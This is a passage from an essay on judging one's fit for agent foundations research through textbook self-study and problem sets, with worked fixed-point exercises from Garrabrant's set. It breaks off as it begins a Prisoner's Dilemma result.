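# Problem sets and textbook self-study as tests of fit for agent foundations and alignment theory

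## What theoretical alignment work asks of a person, and what a test of fit can measure

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that aim at what people want them to aim at. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes technical research on it as a spectrum from experiments on existing models to conceptual and mathematical work about how future systems would behave. Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, theorems, counterexamples and arguments. People who wonder whether they would be good at it are often told to work through mathematics textbooks, do the proof exercises, try an open problem, and judge from the experience. How far to trust that judgement depends on what the research involves day to day and how much of it textbook study can replicate.

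Much of the advice concerns agent foundations, research that seeks mathematical accounts of agents, goals, beliefs and decisions as groundwork for aligning AI. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair compares the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects. No comparable account of agents exists yet. In Altair's rough description, an agent does "something like" maximizing a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), and it has "something like" a model of the world and a boundary with inputs and outputs. A large part of the work is replacing these rough descriptions with mathematical ones.

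### An agent inside the world it reasons about

Standard theory mostly does not address how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Solomonoff induction, for example, is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could be generating the observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It assumes that the predictor is outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to model.

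*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares's study guide for would-be researchers at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a toy version of the difficulty. A "universe" program calls an agent program, which can return One, Two or Three, and converts these into a low, medium or high payoff respectively. The agent prefers the high payoff, but its internal map wrongly lists Two as the way to get it, so it returns Two and receives the medium payoff. The question is which action was the best one available.

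Three seems to be the best action. The natural way to reach that answer is to work out what would happen after each action and pick the best. But this agent is a fixed program inside another fixed program, and it always returns Two. The rules of this small world exclude its returning Three, and Soares argues that the phrase "what would happen if it returned Three" has no definite meaning until someone gives it one.

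An obvious candidate is to replace the call to the agent with Three and run the universe again. This correctly gives the high payoff when the universe calls the agent only once. But suppose the universe runs the agent's code twice, once to choose the action and once inside a predictor that guesses the choice beforehand. Replacing only the call that chooses the action leaves the predictor still computing Two, so the edited program describes a world in which the predictor gets the agent wrong, even though both run the same code in the original program. If the payoff depends on the prediction, the agent will compare its options using the wrong payoffs. When Soares wrote the guide, nobody had a satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals, even for an agent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the universe program.

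### Learning, solving, stating and judging

Work on a question like this mixes four activities, and a person can be good at some of them and poor at others.

One is learning known mathematics. To follow the discussion above at a professional level, a person needs computability theory, probability and some decision theory, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as if it had a utility function. Dovetail (2025), an agent foundations group that Altair co-leads, expects fellowship applicants to be ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics, and lists no other essential knowledge. Learning can also crowd out the rest of the work. Altair admits to a natural plan that starts with learning all of mathematics and never gets past it. The remedy was to start from research problems and learn a new field only after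 it would have been useful a few times.

Theoretical work also involves solving problems that someone has already stated. Unlike an exercise, an open problem had no known solution when it was listed. Dovetail's sample projects for its fellows include solving a problem about "deterministic natural latents", posed by the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, and extending a published theorem in information theory from a single time step to several. A student stuck on an exercise knows that an answer exists and that the tools of the current chapter probably suffice. Someone stuck on an open problem knows neither, and has to keep deciding whether to push on, try to disprove the claim, or stop.

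Stating a problem precisely for the first time is another kind of work. A pre-formal question is one that matters but has no precise statement yet. A formalization is a precise definition or model meant to capture an informal idea, or the act of finding one. Dovetail's sample projects include "formalizing the fragility of value", which has no equation to start from. The fragility of value is the idea that an AI system whose values were slightly different from human ones could lose most of what people care about. Dovetail describes almost all of its ideas as "pre-mathematical", so each project begins by translating an idea into a suitable formalism.

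MIRI's work on logical uncertainty is an example of success here. Soares introduces the topic with a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. An observer may know exactly how the machine works but lack the time to deduce where the ball will land. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this observer, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. The guide still lists a formal theory as missing, but MIRI's researchers later produced one, logical induction, which MIRI's *Research* page summarizes. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for it on a given day as that day's price. The reasoner is good if no efficiently computable trading strategy that takes only limited risk can make unlimited profit from its prices. This turned a vague wish for sensible beliefs about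 unproved mathematics into a condition that people could prove theorems about, and the researchers found an algorithm that meets it.

A statement can be precise and still fail to capture what mattered, so judging whether it does is a separate activity. The rule "overwrite the call and run the program again" was precise, and it took a second example, not a theorem, to reveal its problem. Altair keeps a list of such examples for the concept of optimization, which is roughly the steering of a system into a small part of its possible states. The list includes a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, a gas at equilibrium, biological evolution and human beings. If a proposed definition puts the bottle cap in the same class as evolution, somebody has to decide whether the definition has failed or the bottle cap does belong there.

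Experiments give little help with that decision, at least as Altair sees it. In a later essay, *Agent foundations*, Altair describes days of reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, without ever feeling the need for an experiment. The powerful agents being studied do not exist yet, and researchers are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones. One commenter disagrees at length, arguing that most elegant mathematical structures never describe anything real and that people remember the exceptions. The commenter adds that computation may have been unusually lucky as an intuitive idea that turned out to have a clean definition, and that a theory of agency can be checked against humans and current AI models. Another commenter answers that Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments all began as reasoning.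 The critic replies that experiments later separated the good theories from the bad. The critic has a fair point about feedback, but the practical consequence for someone wondering about their own fit is much the same whoever is right. Outside correction comes late, so researchers have to rely heavily on their own judgement in the meantime.

Textbooks and exercises test learning and solving directly, but they test stating and judging at most indirectly, because a textbook's author has already chosen the definitions and discarded the ones that failed. A student of computability, for example, meets the Turing machine as a finished definition, without the rival candidates. Some exercises come closer, such as those that ask for a counterexample when one assumption of a theorem is dropped, but someone else has still decided which assumption is worth dropping.

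Lasting trouble with the mathematics suggests difficulty with all four activities, because someone who cannot follow a proof will struggle to see what a proposed definition implies. Ease with the mathematics is much weaker evidence of skill at stating and judging, though alignment researchers disagree about how much weaker. This matters for finding work. According to 80,000 Hours, theoretical work has fewer openings than empirical work, especially for contributors, who mainly carry out research rather than set its direction. A strong solver who needs other people to supply the problems will probably find fewer jobs in theory than in empirical research.

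### What one trial can measure

A test of fit is a short trial whose result should change someone's estimate of how well they would do a kind of work. Three years of a doctorate would be informative but take too long to serve as a test, and finishing a chapter that nearly everyone finishes would not change the estimate.

Some invented numbers show how such a test goes wrong. Suppose 100 people work through the same book, and 10 of them would do well at the research. Nine of those 10 finish the book in good spirits, as do 30 of the other 90. Finishing then raises a person's chance of being suitable from 10% to about 23% (9 out of 39), and giving up lowers it to under 2% (1 out of 61). The test wrongly discourages the one suitable person who gave up (a false negative) and wrongly encourages the 30 unsuitable people who finished (false positives).

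People the test wrongly encourages (false positives) eventually find out, but slowly. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, and sets the end of the third year as the point by which there should be enough for a paper. Those it wrongly discourages (false negatives) go on to do something else and may never learn that they were suited to the work. Because the field's success stories come from people who stayed, they contain almost no information about how many suitable people the books put off.

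No short trial can measure research output directly. Dovetail estimates that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how those concepts relate to the research problems, and that results usually take longer than its ten-week fellowship, which it treats as an extended work trial. To select fellows, it interviews applicants twice, then pays them £200 to spend roughly six to ten hours thinking, reading and writing a detailed project proposal, which they discuss in a further interview. Such a proposal requires some stating and judging, which a problem set would mostly leave out.

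A few weeks with a textbook can measure enjoyment, present skill and rate of improvement, which are easy to confuse. A physics graduate who gets through the opening chapters of a probability text quickly has learned mainly that they still remember their old courses. A programmer who has never written a proof may be miserable for the first two weeks because they lack practice, and conclude that the subject is dull. One sitting is enough to gauge present skill, but measuring rate of improvement takes at least two, some weeks apart and on material of similar difficulty. For a beginner, rate of improvement is probably more useful to know, since present skill mostly reflects past schooling.

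Enjoyment also changes. 80,000 Hours warns that it can come after expertise, and advises people to allow time for learning and practice before they switch to something else entirely. Soares tells readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and to change topic if a research area doesn't interest them. These pieces of advice are compatible if a person treats boredom with one book as evidence about that book, and doubts the whole field only after several different topics have failed to interest them despite real practice.

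### Where the practice came from

An early form of the advice came from MIRI, which made agent foundations its focus in 2013, according to its 2024 strategy update. Soares wrote the study guide for students who hoped to become MIRI researchers and for professionals moving in from other fields. It started with introductory textbooks, moved on to research papers, and ended with a web forum, where the fastest way to start contributing was to find and solve an open problem.

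That path has since closed. In March 2019 MIRI added a note to the guide saying that it had been only lightly updated since 2015. MIRI now referred programmers to workshops and engineering jobs, and other readers to a newer introduction, "Embedded Agency", with "Fixed Point Exercises" by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant for those who wanted problems to work on. In June 2022 it added a second note, saying that it was hiring less and recommending guides to independent research. According to its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it turned towards public communication and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, this was because Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had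 grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI still does some alignment research, but calls it a fairly small part of its activities.

In 2026, independent researchers and small groups work on agent foundations. One of these groups, Dovetail, has a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Iliad planned for about 35 people at a specialist conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, and announced more than 100 for a broader August meeting on mathematical approaches to alignment.

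## Choosing a reading list and working through it

Researchers who publish reading lists for newcomers tend to list the mathematics behind their own work. Three of these lists differ so much that a person could do badly on one and well on another, so struggling with a single list is not enough to show that someone is a poor fit for theory in general.

### Three lists and the people they suit

The MIRI guide requires the least at the start. Soares assigns 18 chapters of set theory, four of computability and logic, and five of probability, in any order, then tells readers to choose one research area and study it in depth. The areas vary in difficulty. When Soares wrote the guide, corrigibility (the study of AI systems that don't resist correction by their makers) was so new that a paper or two covered it, while Vingean reflection, which asks how a system could justify trusting a more intelligent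 successor, required formal logic and many technical reports. Linear algebra and topology appear only among the optional tools at the end. The core material suits people who like proving theorems about what proofs and programs can do.

John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) advises students to collect tools from every field and learn to model almost anything. Wentworth reasons that if the tools already used in a field were enough, its problems would be easier than they are. The first course in a subject teaches which questions the subject can answer, and later courses add less. Linear algebra is central to the guide, which also recommends mechanics, differential equations, convex optimization, economics, biology and statistical mechanics, among other subjects. The student keeps 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and tries each new tool on one of them.

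In one sample exercise, N economists each have a basket of goods and a utility function, and the student has to compute who ends up with what after they trade. Wentworth suggests attempting it with only convex optimization as preparation, and admits that this takes a while. The full list took about eight hours to type out, but nobody needs to finish it, because it is "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each part helps even if others are skipped. Wentworth also advises against the list for people who already struggle with a normal course load. It suits people who learn fast and like applying ideas from one field to another.

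The third list is harder and covers background for only one research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which studies agents using the mathematics of machine learning. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on that agenda, offered the list when someone asked on a forum whether the MIRI guide was still up to date. It consists of Goldreich on computational complexity, Durrett on probability, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning*, and a survey of bandit problems by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and has to balance trying new ones against repeating good ones. Durrett's book builds probability on measure theory from the first chapter, so a reader who hasn't taken analysis will struggle for reasons that have little to do with alignment.

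The lists conflict most over analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. Wentworth calls the usual first course mostly useless apart from the practice in writing proofs, and advises students to pick up that skill elsewhere. One reader objected that analysis, abstract algebra and topology are the basis of all higher mathematics. Wentworth replied that later courses review the useful parts as needed. Kosoy's list, however, is hard to work through without analysis. If someone spends a month on analysis and hates it, that is some evidence about their fit for Kosoy's programme but little about their fit for Wentworth's.

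Scott Garrabrant, who had been at MIRI since 2015, also answered the forum question and admitted that he had read basically none of the books in the MIRI guide. He defended only the principles behind the list, which were that people who want to understand something from the ground up should begin with mathematics, that people in a field without settled methods should aim for breadth and foundations, and that people who want to understand how minds work should focus somewhat more on epistemics (logic, probability, information theory and topology), optimization and algorithms. The titles were somebody's best guess at the best textbook on each subject, and Garrabrant said little about them except that he believed Soares had learned from many of them.

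So finishing these particular books is not necessary for doing the research. But Garrabrant presumably learned the mathematics elsewhere, so the answer doesn't show that trouble with the material is harmless. Garrabrant also advised against spending two years on mathematics and then asking MIRI for a job, and suggested that readers check their motives by asking whether they would still want to understand minds if MIRI announced tomorrow that it was switching to global poverty. MIRI has since changed direction, which makes the question less hypothetical.

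Another objection is that even a well-chosen list can keep people away from research for too long. One critic of Wentworth's guide, writing after about a year of study, argued that textbooks on dynamical systems or economics don't give a student research experience or contact with the problem. The critic would instead learn the obvious prerequisites, start posing and solving small problems, and fill gaps as they appear. I find this persuasive as advice about preparation, and it applies even more to a test of fit, which doesn't require working through the whole list.

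People mix the lists in practice. Udell's *Math Upskilling Notes* (2022) draws on both MIRI's and Wentworth's lists and discusses Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* and Jaynes's *Probability Theory*. In *Becoming Stronger*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) described working through the MIRI guide and also studying analysis, topology and differential equations.

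Readers can check whether the older lists are out of date by comparing them with newer courses. Iliad's month-long course, which ran in April 2026, lists deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, information theory and some theoretical computer science as prerequisites, but not set theory. People who would rather have a teacher could take the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety, which is scheduled for 2026–27 and has up to 60 places in Toronto and online. It draws on probability, learning theory, geometry, optimization, game theory and logic.

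A reader with no strong preference could pick the list closest to a research problem that interests them and work through one chapter from it.

### Getting evidence from one chapter

A reasonable first trial is four weeks at about six hours a week. The reader should set the end date before starting.

The chapter should be new to the reader but build on material they already know. Turner (2021), in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, gives the example of someone who starts fluid mechanics without knowing partial differential equations. They have to learn the equations, the physical laws and how these relate to real water all at once. Turner would begin with an easier book, so that the reader is confused about only one thing at a time. This matters even more in a test, because failure on a chapter with two missing prerequisites is hard to interpret.

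*On learning difficult things*, which Soares wrote after about ten weeks with books from a MIRI course list, describes the mistake of starting a text on model theory (roughly, the study of which mathematical structures satisfy a given set of formal statements) with little practice in formal logic. The first chapter made no sense at all. Each chapter took about three passes: one to understand the words and symbols, one to see what the theorems meant, and one to see why anybody would want them. A logic textbook read afterwards was "a cakewalk". Anyone who judged their fit after the first pass through such a book would have mistaken a missing prerequisite for poor fit.

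Before reading each proof, the reader covers it and spends perhaps 45 minutes trying to prove the theorem, because following a proof is much easier than finding one. On the first pass through model theory, Soares could check that every step was valid but still did not understand what was going on.

A standard early result in learning theory illustrates what a reader can learn from attempting a proof. A program has N candidate rules, one of which is always right, and is given m independent labelled examples. It picks any rule that fits them all. The chance that this rule errs on more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most N·e^(−εm).

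A natural first attempt at a proof starts from the rule that the program picked, and it gives everything in the claim except the N. If that rule errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, it fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A reader in a hurry may then mistake the N for a harmless safety margin.

The calculation is valid only for a rule fixed in advance, but the program picked that rule after seeing the examples, because it fitted them. The correct calculation bounds the chance that *any* bad rule fits all the examples. There are at most N bad rules, so this chance is no more than the sum of their separate chances, N·e^(−εm). If no bad rule fits all the examples, the program cannot pick one. With 1,000 rules, 100 examples and ε = 0.1, the correct bound is about 4.5%, while the mistaken argument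 gives about 0.0045%.

A useful log entry for this would be "treated the chosen rule as if I had fixed it in advance; 35 minutes; saw the mistake only after reading the proof". "Stuck for 35 minutes" would tell the reader almost nothing a month later. It helps to sort the failures by kind:

- misreading a symbol or forgetting a definition
- lacking a fact from an earlier subject
- having no idea how to begin
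- having an idea that failed, and not seeing why

Soares found that most of the time spent stuck came from the first kind, which takes hours but is weak evidence about aptitude. The second kind is a reason to change chapters. The last two are closer to research, and it matters whether they become less frequent, or at least more interesting, over the weeks. One failure of either kind means very little. A reader who still cannot begin most of the exercises at the end of the month, despite having the prerequisites, has more reason to worry.

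The log should also record the hours planned and the hours actually spent studying. For model theory, Soares studied for only 30–50% of the planned time, compared with a guessed norm of about 80%, and couldn't tell whether the cause was slow progress or mental exhaustion. In some sessions, Soares felt wide awake but couldn't follow simple proofs that became clear after a rest. A low figure is therefore ambiguous, and is best compared with the same person's figure for other hard material. It is useful to know, for example, if someone can concentrate on difficult programming for four hours but on proofs for only one, even in the fourth week.

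A week after finishing a proof, the reader tries to write it out again from a blank page. Looking up definitions is fine, because the exercise tests whether the reader still grasps the idea. Turner's experience shows why remembering the definitions and understanding the idea need to be separated. After months of studying textbooks, Turner had become better at writing proofs but estimated having forgotten about 95% of the content. In an interview in early 2020, Turner, who was studying algebraic topology at the time, could not integrate x log x, a school calculus problem. Turner responded by reviewing daily with flashcard software, although other people have tried this repeatedly and never kept it up. Someone who forgets a definition may only need flashcards, but someone who cannot recover the argument with every definition at hand probably never understood it.

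Writing the proof in full sentences makes the check stricter. When Soares wrote out explanations of model theory in a text file, he found parts he had only thought he understood. Writing also often made unapproachable exercises easy. Wentworth recommends the same practice because clear explanation is a large part of alignment research.

The reader can take the reconstruction a little further by asking what each assumption was for. In the learning example, independence allows the m probabilities to be multiplied together, and the existence of a perfect rule guarantees that the program finds a rule that fits. A reader might then ask what the program should do if no rule is perfect. Textbooks cover this later, but a reader who asks it unprompted should record it in the log, because it is a small sign of skill at stating problems and a chapter of exercises gives few others.

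Page counts are useful in the log only for keeping one's place. The number of pages someone covers, like their current skill, mostly reflects past schooling, and anyone can raise it by skimming. Counting pages also rewards finishing books to look accomplished. Turner used to finish whole textbooks partly because a list of completed books looks good on a résumé, but now recommends covering the most useful 20–40% of the concepts and exercises and then moving on.

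Soares makes the same point in the MIRI guide when he warns against grinding. He tells readers to skip what they know and to replace or drop a textbook they dislike, because the guide is meant to help them find where they can contribute. Readers can therefore change books in the middle of a trial, as long as they record why in the log. The end date should stay fixed, so that they don't quit after a bad first week or let a slow month turn into the two years that Garrabrant warned about. Stopping partway through a chapter on that date is fine, because the log will still be complete.

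### Two people who tried it

Thomas Kehrenberg studied full time on a six-month stipend of $15,000, which the Long-Term Future Fund awarded in June 2022, according to its *April 2023* (2023) grant report. The fund supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. It has also paid for explicit tests of fit, such as a nine-month part-time stipend of $62,040 that was partly to test someone's fit for theoretical research.

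Kehrenberg wanted to master the background for alignment research and chose what to study by following curiosity. A short account that December suggested listing everything one might read, noting how one honestly feels about each item and why, and then choosing. Kehrenberg argued that curiosity roughly tracks the value of the information, and that textbooks take so much energy that few people get through one without curiosity. Kehrenberg picked topics that sounded interesting from the MIRI guide and Wentworth's, and made topology more appealing by learning it together with category theory. The account also recommended Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises and some research papers, if only to see what kind of mathematics they use.

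Kehrenberg's account is evidence of sustained interest. Kehrenberg also wrote an introduction to dependent type theory, a formal language that can serve as an alternative foundation for mathematics. This is stronger evidence of fit, because explaining a subject in writing is much harder to fake than reading about it. The account contains almost nothing about exercises, hours spent or failed proofs, which is reasonable for reading advice but leaves little to judge ability by.

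Choosing by curiosity also biases the result, because a person who studies only what appeals to them will probably overestimate how much they would enjoy the whole job, which includes work that nobody finds appealing. The bias may be smaller here than in other careers, since theorists have more freedom than most people to choose their questions. A simple correction is to choose one chapter out of curiosity and another because it is needed for a particular research problem, then compare the two logs.

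In the second case, also supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, a student who had enjoyed proof-based classes took an online course in the mathematics of machine learning from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in the summer of 2023. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, with homework, exams and a couple of short programming projects. The student earned an A but found the course quite difficult, and concluded that theoretical alignment was probably a poor fit. In May 2024 the student began a trial of empirical alignment research instead.

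The student's A is good evidence that they could learn known mathematics and solve stated problems at the level of the course. Their difficulty is harder to interpret, because they worked largely alone, with irregular email replies and a single video meeting with the instructor, and missed the casual conversations about homework that had helped on campus. The format may account for some of what felt like a limit of ability. The student also describes almost never knowing how to start a proof problem at first sight, then seeing how it worked after a break, which is ordinary even for people who are good at mathematics.

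A classmate with a linguistics degree and a job developing language-processing software had dropped out because the material was too hard. The student worried that such people would wrongly decide they were unsuited to alignment altogether. The student drew a more careful conclusion, ruling out only theory, but still relied heavily on the same feeling of difficulty.

Other facts might support the decision better. The student did not actively study machine learning between November 2023 and May 2024. If the student lost the wish to continue once the grades stopped, that could matter more than how hard the homework was, although a new full-time job from March 2024 explains some of the gap. The student also expected far more demand for machine learning engineers than for theorists, which is a sensible reason to prefer empirical work but is unrelated to ability.

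One of the more promising signs was a question that the course neither assigned nor graded. The student informally described the no-free-lunch theorem as showing that every learning algorithm does badly on some probability distributions, and wondered how much this matters in practice, given that real phenomena tend to follow patterns. Answering that would require a definition of which distributions count as realistic. An A in the course, however hard the homework, is almost no evidence about whether the student could find a good definition. A few weeks spent on the question would have been a better test of this part of theoretical work, which the course left out.

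## Working a problem set: fixed points and a proof about cooperation

The problem set that MIRI recommended in 2019 is a good example because several of its exercises are short enough to work in full and they require quite different abilities. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged: f(x) = x. The function x/2 + 1 has a fixed point at 2, and x + 1 has none. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every function of a particular kind has a fixed point.

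Scott Garrabrant published *Fixed Point Exercises* in November 2018 in three sets, which solvers can do in any order. The topological set relies on continuity, the diagonal set on giving a function a description of itself as input, and the iterative set mostly on applying a function repeatedly. The contents page, *Fixed Points*, gives the total as about 30 exercises, but the three sets contain 36.

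When people asked Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations, one answer was sometimes that the introductory class in every subfield had helped, and later classes much less. Another was to learn enough to understand all fixed-point theorems. Garrabrant considers these answers very similar, because the theorems come from all over mathematics and the exercises need little more than a first course in each subject. Each of the reading lists favours one kind of mathematics, a problem the exercises partly avoid by covering many. One person who posted answers to the third set, *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, found the abstract exercises much more comfortable than those in ordinary analysis, which is useful to know before choosing between Kosoy's list and Wentworth's.

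Garrabrant says the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety" and are meant to prepare people to think about agent foundations. Garrabrant also calls fixed points central to "(my way of)" thinking about the field, which limits the claim to one researcher's approach. Someone who dislikes these exercises may still be a good match for a researcher who thinks differently.

### Counting colour changes

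The topological set starts with the one-dimensional case of Sperner's lemma. It concerns a row of dots joined by edges, with each dot coloured blue or green, the left end blue and the right end green. An odd number of edges must then join dots of different colours. In the colouring B B G G B G G, the colour changes after the second, fourth and fifth dots, so there are three such edges.

We prove the lemma by walking from left to right and tracking the current colour, which switches at every two-coloured edge and nowhere else. The walk starts on blue, so an even number of switches would end it on blue. It ends on green, so the number of two-coloured edges is odd.

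Garrabrant then suggests using the lemma to prove the intermediate value theorem, which states that a continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1 with f(0) ≤ 0 and f(1) ≥ 0 is zero somewhere in the interval. If f(1) = 0, we are done, so we can assume f(1) is positive. We cut the interval into n equal pieces and colour each division point blue if f is zero or negative there and green if f is positive. The left end is blue and the right end is green, so by the lemma at least one piece has a blue end and a green end. For f(x) = x² − 1/2, this piece runs from 0.7 to 0.8 when n is ten, and from 0.70 to 0.71 when n is a hundred.

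As n increases, we get an infinite sequence of pieces whose lengths shrink to zero. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, any sequence of points in a bounded interval has a convergent subsequence, so some of these pieces close in on a single point x. Their blue ends approach x, and since f is continuous and never positive at a blue end, f(x) cannot be positive. The same argument with the green ends shows that f(x) cannot be negative, so f(x) is zero.

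A fixed-point theorem follows quickly. If f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, then x − f(x) is at most 0 when x = 0 and at least 0 when x = 1. It must therefore equal 0 for some x in the interval, and there f(x) = x.

MIRI's logical induction, which treats probabilities as market prices, uses a theorem of this kind. Suppose a share will pay either $1 or nothing, and a trader's order depends continuously on its price. A rule raises the price if the trader wants to buy and lowers it if the trader wants to sell, but keeps it between $0 and $1. This rule is a continuous function from the interval to itself, so some price is a fixed point. At that price the trader places no order, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and so cannot profit. The full algorithm does this for many shares at once, using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the many-dimensional version of the result above.

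The lemma mainly tests the ability to find an invariant, a feature that stays the same while other things vary. Recolouring one dot in the middle of the row changes the number of two-coloured edges by two or not at all, so the number stays odd whatever colours the middle dots have. Solvers have to find this, or the argument about the walk, on their own.

The word "odd" is already in the exercise, so they do not have to think of it, though doing so was arguably the cleverer step. Proving the intermediate value theorem requires only one two-coloured edge, and there is obviously at least one. Oddness becomes useful three exercises later, in a version with triangles. A large triangle is divided into many small ones, and every corner of a small triangle is coloured red, blue or green. The bottom side of the large triangle has no red, the left side no green and the right side no blue. The claim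 is that an odd number of small triangles have corners of all three colours.

Each small triangle scores one point for every edge that joins blue to green. A three-coloured triangle scores one point, and any other triangle scores zero or two. The total is therefore odd exactly when the number of three-coloured triangles is odd. Blue–green edges inside the large triangle add two points each, because each belongs to two small triangles. On the outside, only the bottom side can have blue–green edges. That side runs from a blue corner to a green one, so by the one-dimensional lemma it has an odd number of them. The total is therefore odd, which proves the claim.

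This proof would fail if the one-dimensional lemma established only that there is at least one two-coloured edge. Somebody had to discover that the stronger claim was needed, and solving the exercise gives no evidence that the solver could have done so. A friend can partly remedy this by hiding the conclusion and asking the solver what can be said about the number of two-coloured edges.

### Cantor's missing row and Lawvere's theorem

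The diagonal set starts with Cantor's proof that every set has more subsets than elements. Suppose that somebody claims to have a list that assigns a subset of S to each element of S and leaves no subset out. A table can record the list. Row a has a 1 in column x if x belongs to the subset assigned to a, and a 0 if it doesn't. For a set with three elements, the table might look like this:

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
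|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 1. This differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2, so it is not a row of the table. The same method works for larger tables and when S is infinite. In each case, the missing subset consists of every x that does not belong to its own assigned subset.

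The mathematician F. William Lawvere published a general form of the argument in 1969. Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x, where a and x both come from a set A and the entries come from a set B. Suppose that the rows include every function from A to B. Then every function g from B to itself has a fixed point. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a short proof:

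1. Apply g to every diagonal entry, which defines a new function h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. The rows include every function from A to B, so some row a is the same as h. That is, E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Look at row a in column a. There E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Cantor's theorem is the case in which B contains only 0 and 1, and g swaps them. This g has no fixed point, so no table can have every possible row.

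If B has two or more elements, no such table exists, because some function from B to itself has no fixed point. Higuchi proves that, for ordinary sets and functions, the assumption holds only if A is nonempty and B has exactly one element, which makes the conclusion trivial. Garrabrant's third diagonal exercise asks the solver to describe the fixed point without mentioning this difficulty. Noticing it unprompted, for instance by trying to construct such a table, is a small sign of skill at judging a statement, which exercises seldom test. The theorem becomes more interesting when the rows need to include only certain functions, such as the computable or continuous ones.

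The next two exercises use computable functions. No program can compute a table of yes/no answers whose rows include every yes/no function that a program can compute for all inputs. If one could, another program could flip the diagonal to compute a function missing from the table. A program that could always tell whether another program halts on a given input would make such a table possible. To fill in row a and column x, it would check whether program a halts on input x, run the program if it does, and enter "no" if it doesn't or if the output isn't a yes/no answer. So no such halting test exists.

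These proofs require the solver to handle self-reference by using the same a as the name of a function and as an input to that function, without confusing the two. They do not require the solver to discover that such different results share a pattern. Cantor published the diagonal argument in 1891, and Lawvere's general form appeared 78 years later.

The last diagonal exercise comes closest to testing that kind of discovery. It asks the solver to think about how all the others are related. It has no simple right or wrong answer, so it is tempting to skip. For someone testing their fit, a page written in answer to it, before reading any discussion of the theorems, is probably better evidence of skill at stating things than another correct proof.

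### Repeating a function until it settles

Starting from 0 and repeatedly applying f(x) = x/2 + 1 gives 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. This happens because f halves the distance between any two numbers. A function g is a contraction if there is some fixed q below 1 such that g(x) and g(y) are never more than q times as far apart as x and y. So f is a contraction with q = 1/2.

Banach's theorem states that a contraction on a nonempty complete space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the function repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence that converges to it. A space here is a set of points with a distance between them. It is complete if it has no gaps, meaning that every sequence whose terms bunch together more and more tightly has a limit in the space.

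The proof adds up the steps. If the first step has length c, the next has length at most qc, the one after that at most q²c, and so on. After n steps, the total length of the remaining steps is at most c·qⁿ/(1 − q). In the example, c is 1, so after three steps the bound is 0.25, exactly the distance from 1.75 to 2. The bound shrinks towards zero, so the terms get arbitrarily close to each other, and by completeness they have a limit L. Applying f to the terms gives the next terms, which also approach L. Since f keeps nearby points near each other, they also approach f(L). Therefore f(L) = L. There can't be two different fixed points, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction has to shrink it.

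With numbers on a line, the solver does not have to choose the space, but that choice matters in a later exercise about Markov chains, which are systems that move between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. Suppose the chance of sun is 0.9 after a sunny day and 0.5 after a rainy one. The weather keeps changing, so neither "sunny" nor "rainy" is a fixed point, but the probability of sun converges to one. If that probability is p today, it is 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) tomorrow, which simplifies to 0.4p + 0.5. This is a contraction with q = 0.4, and starting from 0 it gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.78 and so on, approaching the fixed point 5/6.

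With more than two states, each point of the space is a list of probabilities, and the solver has to find a distance between lists that shrinks. The sum of the absolute differences works. Choosing the space takes some skill, but Garrabrant reveals part of the choice by telling the solver to look for a fixed distribution and use Banach's theorem. A researcher who met the same chain in an unfamiliar problem would first have to realize that they should study the probabilities rather than the states.

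### Two programs that cooperate

The diagonal set also includes Löb's theorem, which leads to a well-known small result in decision theory about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the standard analysis both defect, although they would both be better off if they both cooperated.

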